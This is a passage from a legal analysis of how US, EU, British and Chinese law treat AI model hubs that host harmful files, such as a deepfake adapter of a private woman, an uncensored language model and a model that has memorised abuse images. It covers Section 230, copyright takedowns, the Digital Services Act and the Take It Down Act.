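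American courts have so far resisted broad theories of copyright infringement. In a case against Meta, authors claimed that every output of its Llama models was an infringing adaptation of their books, and the court dismissed the claim, as Anderson recounts in a New York University law journal. In a 1984 case about video recorders, the Supreme Court held that selling a product isn't contributory infringement if the product is capable of substantial lawful use. Anderson thinks this defence suits companies that have no continuing relationship with users, which favours open weights over hosted models. A hub may therefore want a court to call the file a tool if it is accused of copyright infringement in the United States, but not if it faces a criminal law on abusive tools.

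### Data "capable of conversion" into an image

British law on child abuse images applies whether or not anything was copied. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are computer-made pictures that look like indecent photographs of children, and data "capable of conversion" into such pictures. Parliament added this wording in 1994, long before image models existed. Gorwa and Veale are sure that it would cover a generative model under some conditions.

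It is hard to decide which conditions count. If the wording covers any model that could produce such a picture, it covers many general image models, and a large number of people in Britain have committed a serious crime by downloading one. A court would probably look for a narrower reading. It could hold that data are capable of conversion only if they already determine a particular picture, as a JPEG file does. Photographs memorised in file D would then count, but an ordinary image model wouldn't, because its pictures also depend on the user's prompt and the random noise the software starts from.

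A model fine-tuned to make child sexual abuse images is hard to classify as either content or a tool. It may contain no particular image, even though its only purpose is to make them. In 2025 the British government proposed a separate offence for such tools, which suggests that it didn't want to rely on the Protection of Children Act 1978.

### Code as speech

In the United States, a hub could also argue that weights are speech. The First Amendment restricts both civil liability and criminal penalties for speech, so this argument could limit what legislators and courts can do to hubs.

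In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, the text that programmers write and read. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the code was speech because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court left open whether object code, the version that machines run, was also speech. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

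In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code was speech. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is less helpful to hubs. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech, since a programmer could learn from it, but still upheld an order to take it down. It reasoned that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Such a law is valid if it serves a substantial public interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The order also barred Corley from linking to copies elsewhere, which would be a concern for a site like CivArchive.

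The best argument for extending these cases to weights is that speech doesn't have to be readable by the general public. Researchers publish weights to share their results, and others study them. But in all three cases, programmers had written the code and other programmers could read it. Nobody writes weights by hand. Researchers learn about them mainly by experiment, as a biologist learns about a cell, so the fact that weights are worth studying doesn't make them a message from the developer.

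A better argument for protection is that people use models to produce speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink express nothing by themselves. A law that singled out language models might fail for similar reasons. The precedent is less useful to a hub facing an ordinary negligence claim, because negligence law applies to everyone.

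Even if a court treated weights as speech, *Corley* would allow many restrictions on what they do. Adapters are a harder case than DVD software, though, because a ban on adapters that make sexual pictures of real women targets what the pictures show, and courts examine laws about content more strictly. Such a ban might still survive, since several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent.

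### Files A and D

File A, the adapter trained on photographs of a private woman, mainly reconstructs, meaning that it makes new pictures with her face instead of returning those photographs. It may have memorised some of them because there were so few, but copyright would then protect whoever took them. On the Munich court's reasoning, she may have a claim if they are selfies, but if a friend took them, any claim would be the friend's.

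Her real complaint is about her likeness. Gorwa and Veale ask when the law should treat a model as equivalent to a picture it could produce. The law might do so as soon as the model can produce the picture, or only once somebody supplies or publicises a prompt that works. File A's page shows sexual pictures of her and would normally give the trigger word, so it meets even the second, stricter condition. English law on intimate images applies to pictures that appear to show the victim, so it covers the previews but may not cover the adapter.

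European data protection law may suit her better, because it covers any information relating to an identifiable person, even if it is false. File A's only purpose is to reproduce one named woman's face, so a hub would struggle to argue that the file doesn't relate to her. Calling it a tool wouldn't help the hub much either, because it has so few other uses.

With file D, the novel and the abuse images raise different problems of proof. A publisher can send the hub a short prompt and the page of the novel it produces, and the hub can repeat the test in minutes. The case for treating memorised abuse images as images is stronger, because the 1978 wording fits them closely. But the hub can't safely run the same kind of test, so it would have to rely on the police or another authorised body.

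Repackaged copies of file D probably contain the same pages, but someone would have to test each copy to be sure.

The status of the weights matters less if the hub also runs file D for its users, because the hub would then produce a new copy of the page each time a user's prompt led the model to output it. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini models.

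## Immunity regardless of knowledge: Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims over "information" that their users provide. Courts have read that word broadly, so a hub can often avoid arguing about whether a file is content, a copy or a tool. Congress passed the law in 1996, after a state court held that the operator of an online message board could be liable for its users' defamatory posts.

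Unlike most safe harbours, Section 230 continues to protect a host after it learns about the material. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) describes a California lawsuit against a website that refused to remove accusations even though the user who posted them had agreed to their removal. The court held that the site was immune. On that approach, the woman in file A would have no claim against a hub that refused to delete the adapter, even if she proved that it depicts her.

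No reported decision applies Section 230 to a model hub. The closest precedents concern app stores and malicious programs, and some of them conflict. Each federal appeals court, or circuit, covers a group of states and can interpret Section 230 differently from the others until the Supreme Court settles the question, so a hub's protection may depend on where the victim sues.

### The three elements

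Under the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), a defendant seeking immunity must show that it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that the information came from someone else.

A hub easily meets Section 230's service requirement, because the statute covers any service that gives many users access to a server. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit treated Apple's App Store as such a service, and a hub works in much the same way.

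*Diep* also helps hubs on what counts as publishing. Two users downloaded a malicious app called Toast Plus and sued Apple for negligence and under several computer-crime and privacy laws. The court held that Section 230 barred these claims because they were based on Apple authorising the app, monitoring it badly or failing to remove it, all of which are publishing decisions. A claim that a hub should have rejected or deleted a model would probably fail for the same reason. *Diep* is an unpublished decision, though, so it doesn't bind later courts.

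Weights are less certain to count as "information", but the precedents favour the hub here too. *Green v. AOL* (2003), in the Third Circuit, involved a "punter", a program that one chat-room user sent to freeze another's computer. Out-Law News reports that the trial court had read "information" to include electronic signals such as software instructions, and the appeals court agreed. The court in *Diep* took the same view of an app. If a program written to crash a computer is information, it is hard to see why a file of numbers wouldn't be. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, noted both cases in *EZ Lynk* but left the question open.

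Together these precedents give a hub a strong defence when it only stores files A, B and C. The uploader made file A and its sexual previews, and the "uncensored" label on file B is also the uploader's. The hospital attacked with file C would be in much the same position as the users in *Diep*, whose claims for negligence and under the federal computer-crime law both failed.

### Federal crime, intellectual property and sex trafficking

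Section 230 has exceptions, and file D falls under two of them. The U.S. Code's *Title 47* leaves federal criminal law unaffected, specifically including the laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. Federal prosecutors could therefore charge a hub that knowingly kept a model containing illegal images. They could also charge one that knowingly helped with a fraud using file B or an attack using file C, but they would have to prove what the hub knew.

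This exception gives victims little help because courts have generally limited it to prosecutions. In *Section 230 Protect Apple’s App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft*, Goldman notes that the trial court in *Diep* applied Section 230 to civil claims based on federal crimes. In *Amy v. Apple*, people depicted in child abuse images sued Apple for not using NeuralHash, a system for detecting known images. According to Goldman's roundup, a California court found in October 2025 that Section 230 was one of the obstacles to their case. A child whose pictures file D had memorised could face the same obstacle.

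Section 230 also doesn't limit intellectual property law, so the novel's publisher could sue over file D under copyright law, which has its own notice system. File A is harder. Many states give people a right to control the use of their likeness, but courts disagree about whether a state right counts as intellectual property under Section 230. Goldman writes that Section 230 blocks state intellectual property claims in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, but that courts elsewhere have mostly not accepted this. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit let a television newsreader sue over an advertisement that used her photograph. The woman in file A might therefore have a claim in Pennsylvania that she wouldn't have in California. Even in Pennsylvania she might struggle, because these rights often protect the commercial value of a person's image and she isn't famous.

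In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §230* explains that the exception permits certain civil claims and state criminal charges. It would rarely apply to the four files, because trafficking law concerns commercial sex acts, and file A produces invented pictures.

### When the hub adds something of its own

A hub loses protection for information it helped to create, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. Courts ask whether the defendant materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, so that the rule doesn't cover every website that formats a post.

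EZ Lynk failed that test, at least at an early stage of its case. It sold a device that plugs into a car, along with an online service from which drivers could download other companies' software, including "delete tunes" that disable emissions controls. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had previewed the system for two companies that went on to make such tunes, that it ran a Facebook forum with one of them, and that its support staff had helped drivers install the tunes. The Second Circuit held that these allegations, if true, suggested that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers and worked with them.

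Goldman objects that all app stores help developers make compatible apps. Hubs do too, by publishing technical instructions for uploaders. But general instructions have little to do with what makes a particular model harmful. A hub would be at much greater risk of liability if its staff helped the maker of file B remove the refusals, or answered a user's questions about running it for fraud.

By this test, converting a file is fairly safe for the hub. Compressing file B makes it easier to run, but the uploader had already removed its refusals. The definitions in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) also help the hub, because they cover tools that "reorganize, or translate content". Generating a preview is riskier. If the hub's own system uses file A to make a sexual sample picture, the hub has helped to create what the woman is complaining about.

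Two cases about the same investment scam, in which Facebook advertisements lured people into buying a nearly worthless Chinese stock, show how much a platform's contribution to content can matter. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the victims in *Bouck v. Meta* sued for negligence and for aiding fraud, alleging that Meta's generative AI had contributed to the advertisements. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, writes that the court decided "relatively easily" that such help could defeat the Section 230 defence. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, other victims complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, and Section 230 protected the company. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the *Bouck* victims later lost because federal securities law overrode their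 claims. A hub that loses its immunity may also have other defences.

### Ranking and promotion

*Suddeth* follows the usual view that ranking other people's content is part of publishing it. The Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is the main exception. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. The Supreme Court had recently held that platforms engage in protected speech when they curate feeds. The Third Circuit reasoned that the recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover.

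The Third Circuit acknowledged that its ruling might conflict with earlier decisions in other circuits, including the Second and Ninth. Mondaq reports that a New York appeals court later disagreed with the ruling in *Patterson v. Meta*, holding that Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. Commentators have also criticised the Third Circuit's reasoning. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) points out that the Supreme Court's majority never used the phrase "first-party speech" and was discussing the First Amendment. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) defends the outcome but doubts the argument.

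Even under *Anderson*, most of what a hub shows its visitors may be safe. The court said that TikTok might have looked more like a "repository" if Nylah had found the video by searching. Someone who finds file B by typing "uncensored" into a hub's search box is in that position. A list of models that staff chose to feature would be much closer to TikTok's recommendations. Hugging Face's trending list falls in between. Visitors see it without searching, but if it ranks models only by downloads and likes, the hub can argue that the list doesn't express the hub's own judgment. The Third Circuit didn't decide how to treat such a formula.

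### Paid requests

Civitai's bounties for models of real people would test Section 230 in another way. In *EZ Lynk*, the Second Circuit cited with approval an older case against Accusearch, a company that sold confidential phone records. Accusearch lost its immunity because it had solicited the unlawful material and paid researchers to obtain it. A hub that offered its own money for file A would be in a similar position. But users chose what to request through Civitai's bounties and offered the reward, so Civitai could argue that it provided only a place to post requests and a currency.

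Profit alone usually doesn't remove protection. In a trademark dispute from Goldman's roundup, a flower retailer sued Teleflora, which runs online shops for florists. The court held that Section 230 covered the state-law claims even if Teleflora supervised the shops and profited from them.

Courts are less consistent when the platform handles the transaction. A Louisiana court upheld a New Orleans rule that stopped Airbnb from collecting fees on unlawful bookings, because it saw booking as separate from publishing the listing. A Nevada court accepted Airbnb's Section 230 argument against a county rule requiring it to verify and monitor listings. In an April brief to the Ninth Circuit, Apple (2026) argued that processing payments for other companies' apps is part of publishing them. If courts reject that argument, a hub that takes payment for a particular model could face claims that a hub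 offering the same file for free would not.

### Claims about the platform's design

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a platform works. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat, saying that a filter that displayed a user's speed encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because the claim didn't depend on anything users had posted.

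Such claims against social media companies have since become common. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 didn't bar claims that Instagram's features harm children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. A month earlier, a jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed them for her social media addiction, as Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports.

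A design claim is harder to bring against a hub. A feed that keeps a teenager awake can harm her whatever the posts say, but a download button harms the woman in file A only because of the file it delivers. Under *Diep*, the theory of injury must be "fully independent" of the platform's role in monitoring or publishing other people's content. A complaint that the hub should have compared new uploads with hashes of deleted models would probably fail that test, as the similar complaint in *Amy v. Apple* did. A victim might do better to challenge a tool that runs models with one click, but she would still have to explain how it could have injured her without the uploader's file.

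The hub's own promises are easier to challenge. In *Diep*, Section 230 didn't protect Apple's statements that its store was safe, because Apple had made them itself. A user who relied on a hub's false claim that it scans for malware could sue. The woman in file A couldn't easily sue on this basis because she probably never read the hub's promises, let alone relied on them.

### The model's output

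Most legal writing on AI and Section 230 concerns what a model produces, and much less concerns the model file. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue that AI shouldn't have blanket immunity and that whether it is protected depends on technical details. They conclude that when a model generates something new in response to a prompt, Section 230 doesn't protect the company responsible for it, because nobody else provided that information. They allow that a base model, or one trained to follow instructions, might still be protected in some situations.

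The defence is more plausible when a model repeats its training data. If file D reproduces a defamatory article word for word, a company running it can argue that the article's author provided the information. The defence is weaker if the model invents an accusation. Memorisation also makes it easier to describe the novel in file D as someone else's information, but Section 230 can't stop the publisher's copyright claim because it has an exception for intellectual property.

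Henderson and colleagues also ask whether Section 230 covers models that run offline, since a program on someone's own computer may not be an interactive computer service. This is a bigger problem for developers than for hubs, because a hub distributes the weights through an online service. A claim over that distribution still treats the hub as a publisher, whatever the user does with the weights afterwards.

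Hosted inference changes the hub's position. If Civitai's servers use file A to make a sexual picture, Civitai could say that it only supplied a neutral tool, since the uploader trained the adapter and the user wrote the prompt. But a company counts as the provider of information if it is even partly responsible for creating it, and the picture didn't exist until Civitai's machines made it. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that Congress never chose to protect companies that create new messages themselves. That argument seems right for a picture like this, and it would leave Civitai open to a claim over the picture even if it remained immune for storing the adapter.

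Courts have moved in this direction without settling the matter. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges have become more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases early under Section 230. Morrison Foerster wrote in May 2026 that it was still unresolved whose speech an AI output is. In one pending case, a Minnesota solar company is suing over Google's AI search summaries, which the company says falsely told customers that the state had sued it (discussed in *Daily Journal's Defamation by chatbot*).

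A lawsuit over child abuse images bears more directly on open weights. Miller (2026) reports in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* that three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's xAI in March 2026, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photographs of them into such images. In July their lawyers added Stability AI, which had released the weights of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, according to NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. The law firm Lieff Cabraser says the claims rest partly on federal trafficking law and on a statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue. A ruling against Stability wouldn't necessarily affect hubs, because Stability developed its own model, while a hub can argue that someone else developed the models it hosts.

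### The argument over immunity

Supporters of Section 230 point first to the volume of material that hosts carry. In an early decision quoted in *EZ Lynk*, an appeals court said that hosts could not possibly "screen each of their millions of postings" and would restrict what people could say if they were liable for every post. Supporters also worry about the cost of litigation. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit judge Alex Kozinski wrote that close cases must go in favour of immunity, or websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, argue that the law's main benefit is therefore the early dismissal of lawsuits.

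The Ninth Circuit weakened that benefit on 10 August 2026 when it held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must now usually defend it to the end before it can appeal on that ground. The EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that services will "take down users' speech in response to spurious legal threats". Civitai reacted similarly to pressure from payment companies in 2025.

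Opponents say courts have extended the law far beyond its wording. In a separate opinion in *Anderson*, Judge Paul Matey wrote that TikTok read Section 230 "to permit casual indifference to the death of a ten-year-old girl". He would protect a platform for hosting a video but not for distributing one it knew could be harmful. Justice Clarence Thomas has complained that platforms accept responsibility for their websites when it brings constitutional protection but "disclaim any obligations" when it might bring liability. McBrien (2025), in *Sanity Prevails*, called EZ Lynk's defence "one of the most egregious recent tech industry attempts" to stretch the law.

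The argument from volume is convincing for unexamined uploads, but much weaker once the woman in file A has sent the hub a link to the adapter and proof of who she is. Supporters can reply that false complaints take far more work to investigate than to send. That is a reason to set conditions for complaints, but Section 230 lets a hub ignore complaints altogether.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not repealed Section 230 or excluded AI from it by early December 2026. Senator Josh Hawley has called for full repeal. In 2023 he also proposed a bill to deny AI companies immunity for content that their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Fortune, 2025). That bill would have mattered most for hosted inference, because a hub that only stores weights doesn't generate anything. In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would end Section 230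 two years after the bill's enactment, which would remove the defence for storage as well.

A narrower proposal could affect hubs almost as much. A marked-up text from Senator Warner's office would change the current law to protect "speech" instead of "information", and would remove protection from a host that accepted payment to make the speech available. A hub would then have to argue that weights are speech, a question no court has decided.

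Other proposals focus on AI companies' duties. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled by the end of that month. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In mid-November, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill.

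None of these proposals had produced a general federal law overriding state AI rules by early December. But Section 230 already overrides conflicting state laws, except where one of its exceptions applies. A state can make it a crime to upload file A and prosecute the uploader, but it may be unable to punish the hub for leaving the file online.

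## Protection that ends with knowledge: copyright notices, the EU rules and a Chinese ruling

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so a hub risks liability if it ignores a complaint about a copied novel, though it may not if it ignores one about a woman's face. Under the compromise Congress chose for copyright, a host isn't liable for what its users store until it learns of an infringement, and it stays protected if it then removes the material quickly. The European Union has a similar rule for almost every kind of unlawful material. Under both laws, the case against a hub depends on what it knew about a particular file and when.

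### Section 512 and the novel in file D

Section 512(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects a host against damages for infringing material that it stores "at the direction of a user". To qualify, a hub must register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It doesn't have to search its site for infringements.

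Suppose the publisher of the novel in file D complains. Its notice must identify the novel and the file, and give the file's location. It must also include a signature, contact details, a statement that the publisher believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and a declaration under penalty of perjury that the sender may act for the copyright owner. An incomplete notice usually doesn't count as evidence that the hub knew of the infringement. But if the notice identifies the novel and the file and includes contact details, the hub must try to reach the sender or otherwise help to complete the notice. The publisher doesn't have to show that the model can reproduce the novel, though a prompt that makes the model do so would make the notice more convincing.

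The hub must then remove the file "expeditiously", which the statute doesn't define, and promptly tell the uploader. The uploader can send a counter-notice declaring under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. It must give the uploader's name, address and telephone number and accept that a US federal court can hear the case. The hub forwards the counter-notice to the publisher and restores the file 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the publisher sues first. A hub that follows these steps isn't liable to the uploader for removing the file or to the publisher for restoring it. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice or counter-notice must pay for the resulting damage.

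A hub can also lose its protection without receiving a notice if it is aware of facts that make an infringement "apparent" and does nothing, or if it has "the right and ability to control" the infringing activity and earns money directly from it. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit read both conditions narrowly, holding that the first requires knowledge of specific infringements and the second requires more than the power to delete a file. Hugging Face's general income from selling computing time would therefore probably not count against it. A hub would be in more danger if it took a share of every payment for one infringing model, especially if its staff had chosen to sell it.

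Some of what hubs do falls outside this safe harbour. SeaArt copies files from other hubs, so it can't easily argue that it stores them at a user's direction. CivArchive's links come under a separate part of Section 512 with similar conditions. A hub that runs file D and delivers a page of the novel is doing more than storing the file, so it would need another defence.

### The Digital Services Act

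The hosting rule in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is almost unchanged from a directive of 2000. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for information a user stores if it doesn't know the information is illegal, or if it acts promptly once it finds out. When a victim claims damages, the host can also lose protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 bars any general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, but courts can still order a host to deal with a particular item. The DSA also applies to foreign companies that offer services in the EU.

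The DSA doesn't mention model weights, but it defines illegal content as any information that is unlawful "in itself or in relation to an activity". That definition is broad enough to include a file of numbers. So the ordinary hosting rules still apply to model hubs, which Gorwa and Veale found EU legislators had largely overlooked.

A hub can probably rank and categorise models without losing its protection. *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts* (Keller, 2026) describes an earlier case, *Cyando*, in which YouTube kept its immunity even though it recommended videos, indexed them for search and sorted them into categories. Hugging Face's search filters and trending list work in much the same way.

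The DSA also requires every host to give people an easy way to report illegal content online (Article 16) and to give the uploader reasons if it removes or restricts a file (Article 17). Hosts that make users' material public, as hubs do, must let the uploader and the person who complained challenge the decision free of charge for at least six months, and can't leave those challenges entirely to software (Article 20). Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from Article 20, which may help the smallest image hubs.

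The DSA's heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create and pay for independent audits. Hugging Face is probably below that threshold, since Huang put its users at 18 million worldwide, although the DSA also counts visitors without an account. A hub below the threshold must handle complaints carefully, but the DSA doesn't require it to study in advance whether its service helps people make abusive images.

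### A woman reports file A

Suppose the woman in file A lives in the EU and finds the adapter. Under Article 16, her notice should explain why the adapter is illegal, give its exact web address, include her name and email address, and confirm that she is acting in good faith. She could write that the adapter reproduces her face without her consent and that the page shows sexual pictures of her. She doesn't have to prove who made it, how he trained it or whether anyone has used it. A photograph of herself would help, because a moderator has no other way to tell that she is the person in the previews.

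Under the DSA, her notice gives the hub knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The previews should meet that test, because a 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to publish fabricated sexual pictures of someone without consent if serious harm is likely. It is less clear whether the adapter does, because the directive refers to "images, videos or similar material" and an adapter consists of model weights.

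Her best argument against the adapter itself is that it processes her personal data without her consent. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of European data protection authorities (EDPB), supports this argument. It says that a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice, for example, can't count as anonymous. An adapter that mimics a face is very similar, so a hub that deleted the previews but kept the adapter would be taking a serious risk.

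Renamed copies are harder for her to deal with. Her notice gives the hub knowledge of the item at the address she sent, but not of the same file on another account under the name "Test model". Copyright owners in the United States have long had this difficulty. The Copyright Alliance (2020), which represents them, complained of a "whack-a-mole problem" in which users repost material as soon as a host removes it.

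A court can order more than a notice requires. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of an unlawful post, and also equivalent ones if the host doesn't have to assess each one independently. The hub could find identical copies of file A by their hashes, but someone would have to load a converted or retrained version and look at the face it produces. The court probably didn't want to impose that sort of assessment, so the woman would have to find and report those versions herself.

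The hub must also tell the uploader why it removed the adapter. It may reveal who complained only where strictly necessary, which matters if he is her classmate or colleague, although he could easily guess who it was. He might reply that she had agreed to the adapter, or that it shows someone else with the same name. If the hub believes him and restores the adapter, she can use the same complaints system, go to an out-of-court dispute body or sue.

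In the United States, she could use Section 512 only if she owned the copyright in something the hub was storing. If the uploader had posted her selfies next to the adapter, she could have them removed and ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the hub to identify him. But she couldn't use it to remove the previews, because they are new pictures and copyright doesn't protect a person's face.

### The Take It Down Act

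Congress has since created a removal procedure that doesn't depend on copyright. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes, subject to some further conditions. It also gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove such an image and make "reasonable efforts" to remove any known identical copies. The person depicted must sign the request, say where the image is, state briefly that they didn't consent and give their contact details. Unlike Section 512, the Act gives the uploader no counter-notice and sets no specific penalty for a false request.

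The Act applies to services that primarily provide a forum for "user-generated content", with images, videos and games among the examples. It almost certainly covers Civitai. Its coverage of Hugging Face is a little less certain, because users there mostly upload models and datasets, which aren't listed. But the list only gives examples, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, seems to take a broad view. The FTC (2026) prepared a template letter warning "covered platforms" that they lacked a removal process. The template's file name includes "nudify", which suggests the FTC meant it for services that generate fake nudes.

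Even if the Act covers a hub, the removal duty probably extends only to pictures. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) refers to "intimate photos or videos", and the Act itself uses the term "intimate visual depiction". Congress took that term from an earlier statute, which relies on the definition of a visual depiction in federal child abuse law. The woman could still argue that the adapter qualifies, because that definition includes data "capable of conversion into a visual image", nearly the same phrase as in the British law on pseudo-photographs.

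She would probably lose. The person must appear in the depiction, and a fake must look authentic to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. Nobody can view file A, because no picture exists until a user loads the adapter and enters a prompt. The hub would have to delete the sexual previews within 48 hours but could leave up the file used to make more of them.

The duty to remove copies doesn't close this gap. According to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*, the FTC encourages platforms to use hashes to stop removed images from spreading. A hash of a preview would find copies of that preview, but not a new picture made with the adapter. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) adds that what counts as reasonable efforts is still uncertain.

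The FTC can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, which should make hubs answer requests. The woman receives none of that money, and the removal provisions don't give her a right to sue the hub.

### File B and the missing victim

These procedures work badly for file B, the language model without refusals. Suppose a fraudster uses it to cheat the pensioner, and her bank asks the hub to remove it. Under the DSA, the bank has to explain why the file is illegal. The fraudster's messages were illegal, but no general rule of EU law bans a language model for failing to refuse requests. The bank could argue that file B is illegal "in relation to" fraud. By the same reasoning, file C would be illegal in relation to the hospital attack, and so would any other software used in a crime. A moderator couldn't settle that argument without a detailed legal examination, so the notice wouldn't give the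 hub the knowledge that ends its protection.

American law offers the bank even less. Only a copyright owner can use Section 512 to request a takedown, and the developer of the original model has no infringement to report if its licence allows modified versions. The Take It Down Act doesn't apply because file B isn't an intimate picture of anyone.

More complaints wouldn't help the bank much. If a hundred banks reported frauds, the hub's staff would know that criminals use uncensored models, but not which downloader was planning the next fraud or that this copy of the model was unlawful. If a court treated such general knowledge as enough to end protection, hubs would lose it for almost every capable model they carry. The bank would have a much better case if the model's page advertised it for fraud, because the bank could quote the page in its notice.

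A notice about a model can also come too late. A notice about a picture can come early enough to stop most people from seeing it, but Gorwa and Veale point out that a generative model can be connected to automated systems that spread its output across the internet. By the time the bank has evidence of a fraud, the fraudster has his own copy of file B and no longer needs the hub. The bank would also have to report the repackaged copies one at a time.

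### The Ultraman adapter in Hangzhou

A Chinese court went further than the notice system by holding a platform responsible for what it should have noticed. Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology ran a website where people could train adapters and generate images. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) explains that a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, chose a base model and had the platform train a LoRA adapter. The adapter's cover and sample pictures closely resembled Ultraman. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* reports that the platform's homepage displayed AI-generated pictures under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The company holding the Chinese rights sued in February 2024.

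The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted that the platform hadn't created or distributed the infringing pictures. But according to Hogan Lovells, the court found that the platform had breached its duty of care by doing nothing to stop people from generating variations on a clearly recognisable character. The court rejected the platform's safe harbour defence, held it liable for contributing to the user's infringement, and ordered it to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,000).

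The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision on 30 December 2024. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that the court found "constructive knowledge", meaning that the platform should have known what the user was doing even if nobody had told it.

A court in Shanghai reached the opposite result in November 2025. In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, a user had trained and published adapters of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The court held the user liable but cleared the platform, because it had a complaints procedure and copyright rules in its user agreement, and there was no evidence of fault. The full judgment wasn't public when Chambers described the case, so it is hard to tell why the outcomes differed. Ultraman's fame and the "IP Works" heading may have mattered, since both made it harder for the Hangzhou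 company to claim it hadn't noticed the infringement.

A hub that only stores finished files can argue that its situation differs from the Ultraman case. The Hangzhou company trained the adapter on its own machines and generated pictures for users, so it had several chances to step in. Civitai also offers training and image generation, which makes it closer to the Hangzhou company than Hugging Face is when Hugging Face only stores an adapter.

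The Hangzhou approach also helps the owners of famous characters more than the woman in file A, because a moderator recognises Ultraman at a glance but has never seen her. She would have to argue that a private person's name next to sexual pictures was enough to warn the site. In a case against Civitai, she could add that the site has its own flag for models of real people.

### Russmedia and personal data

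The EU's Court of Justice has since imposed duties that begin before anyone complains. In August 2018, someone posted a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace saying that a woman offered sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Data protection* (2025). A second court reversed the award, ruling that Russmedia was only a host, and a third asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

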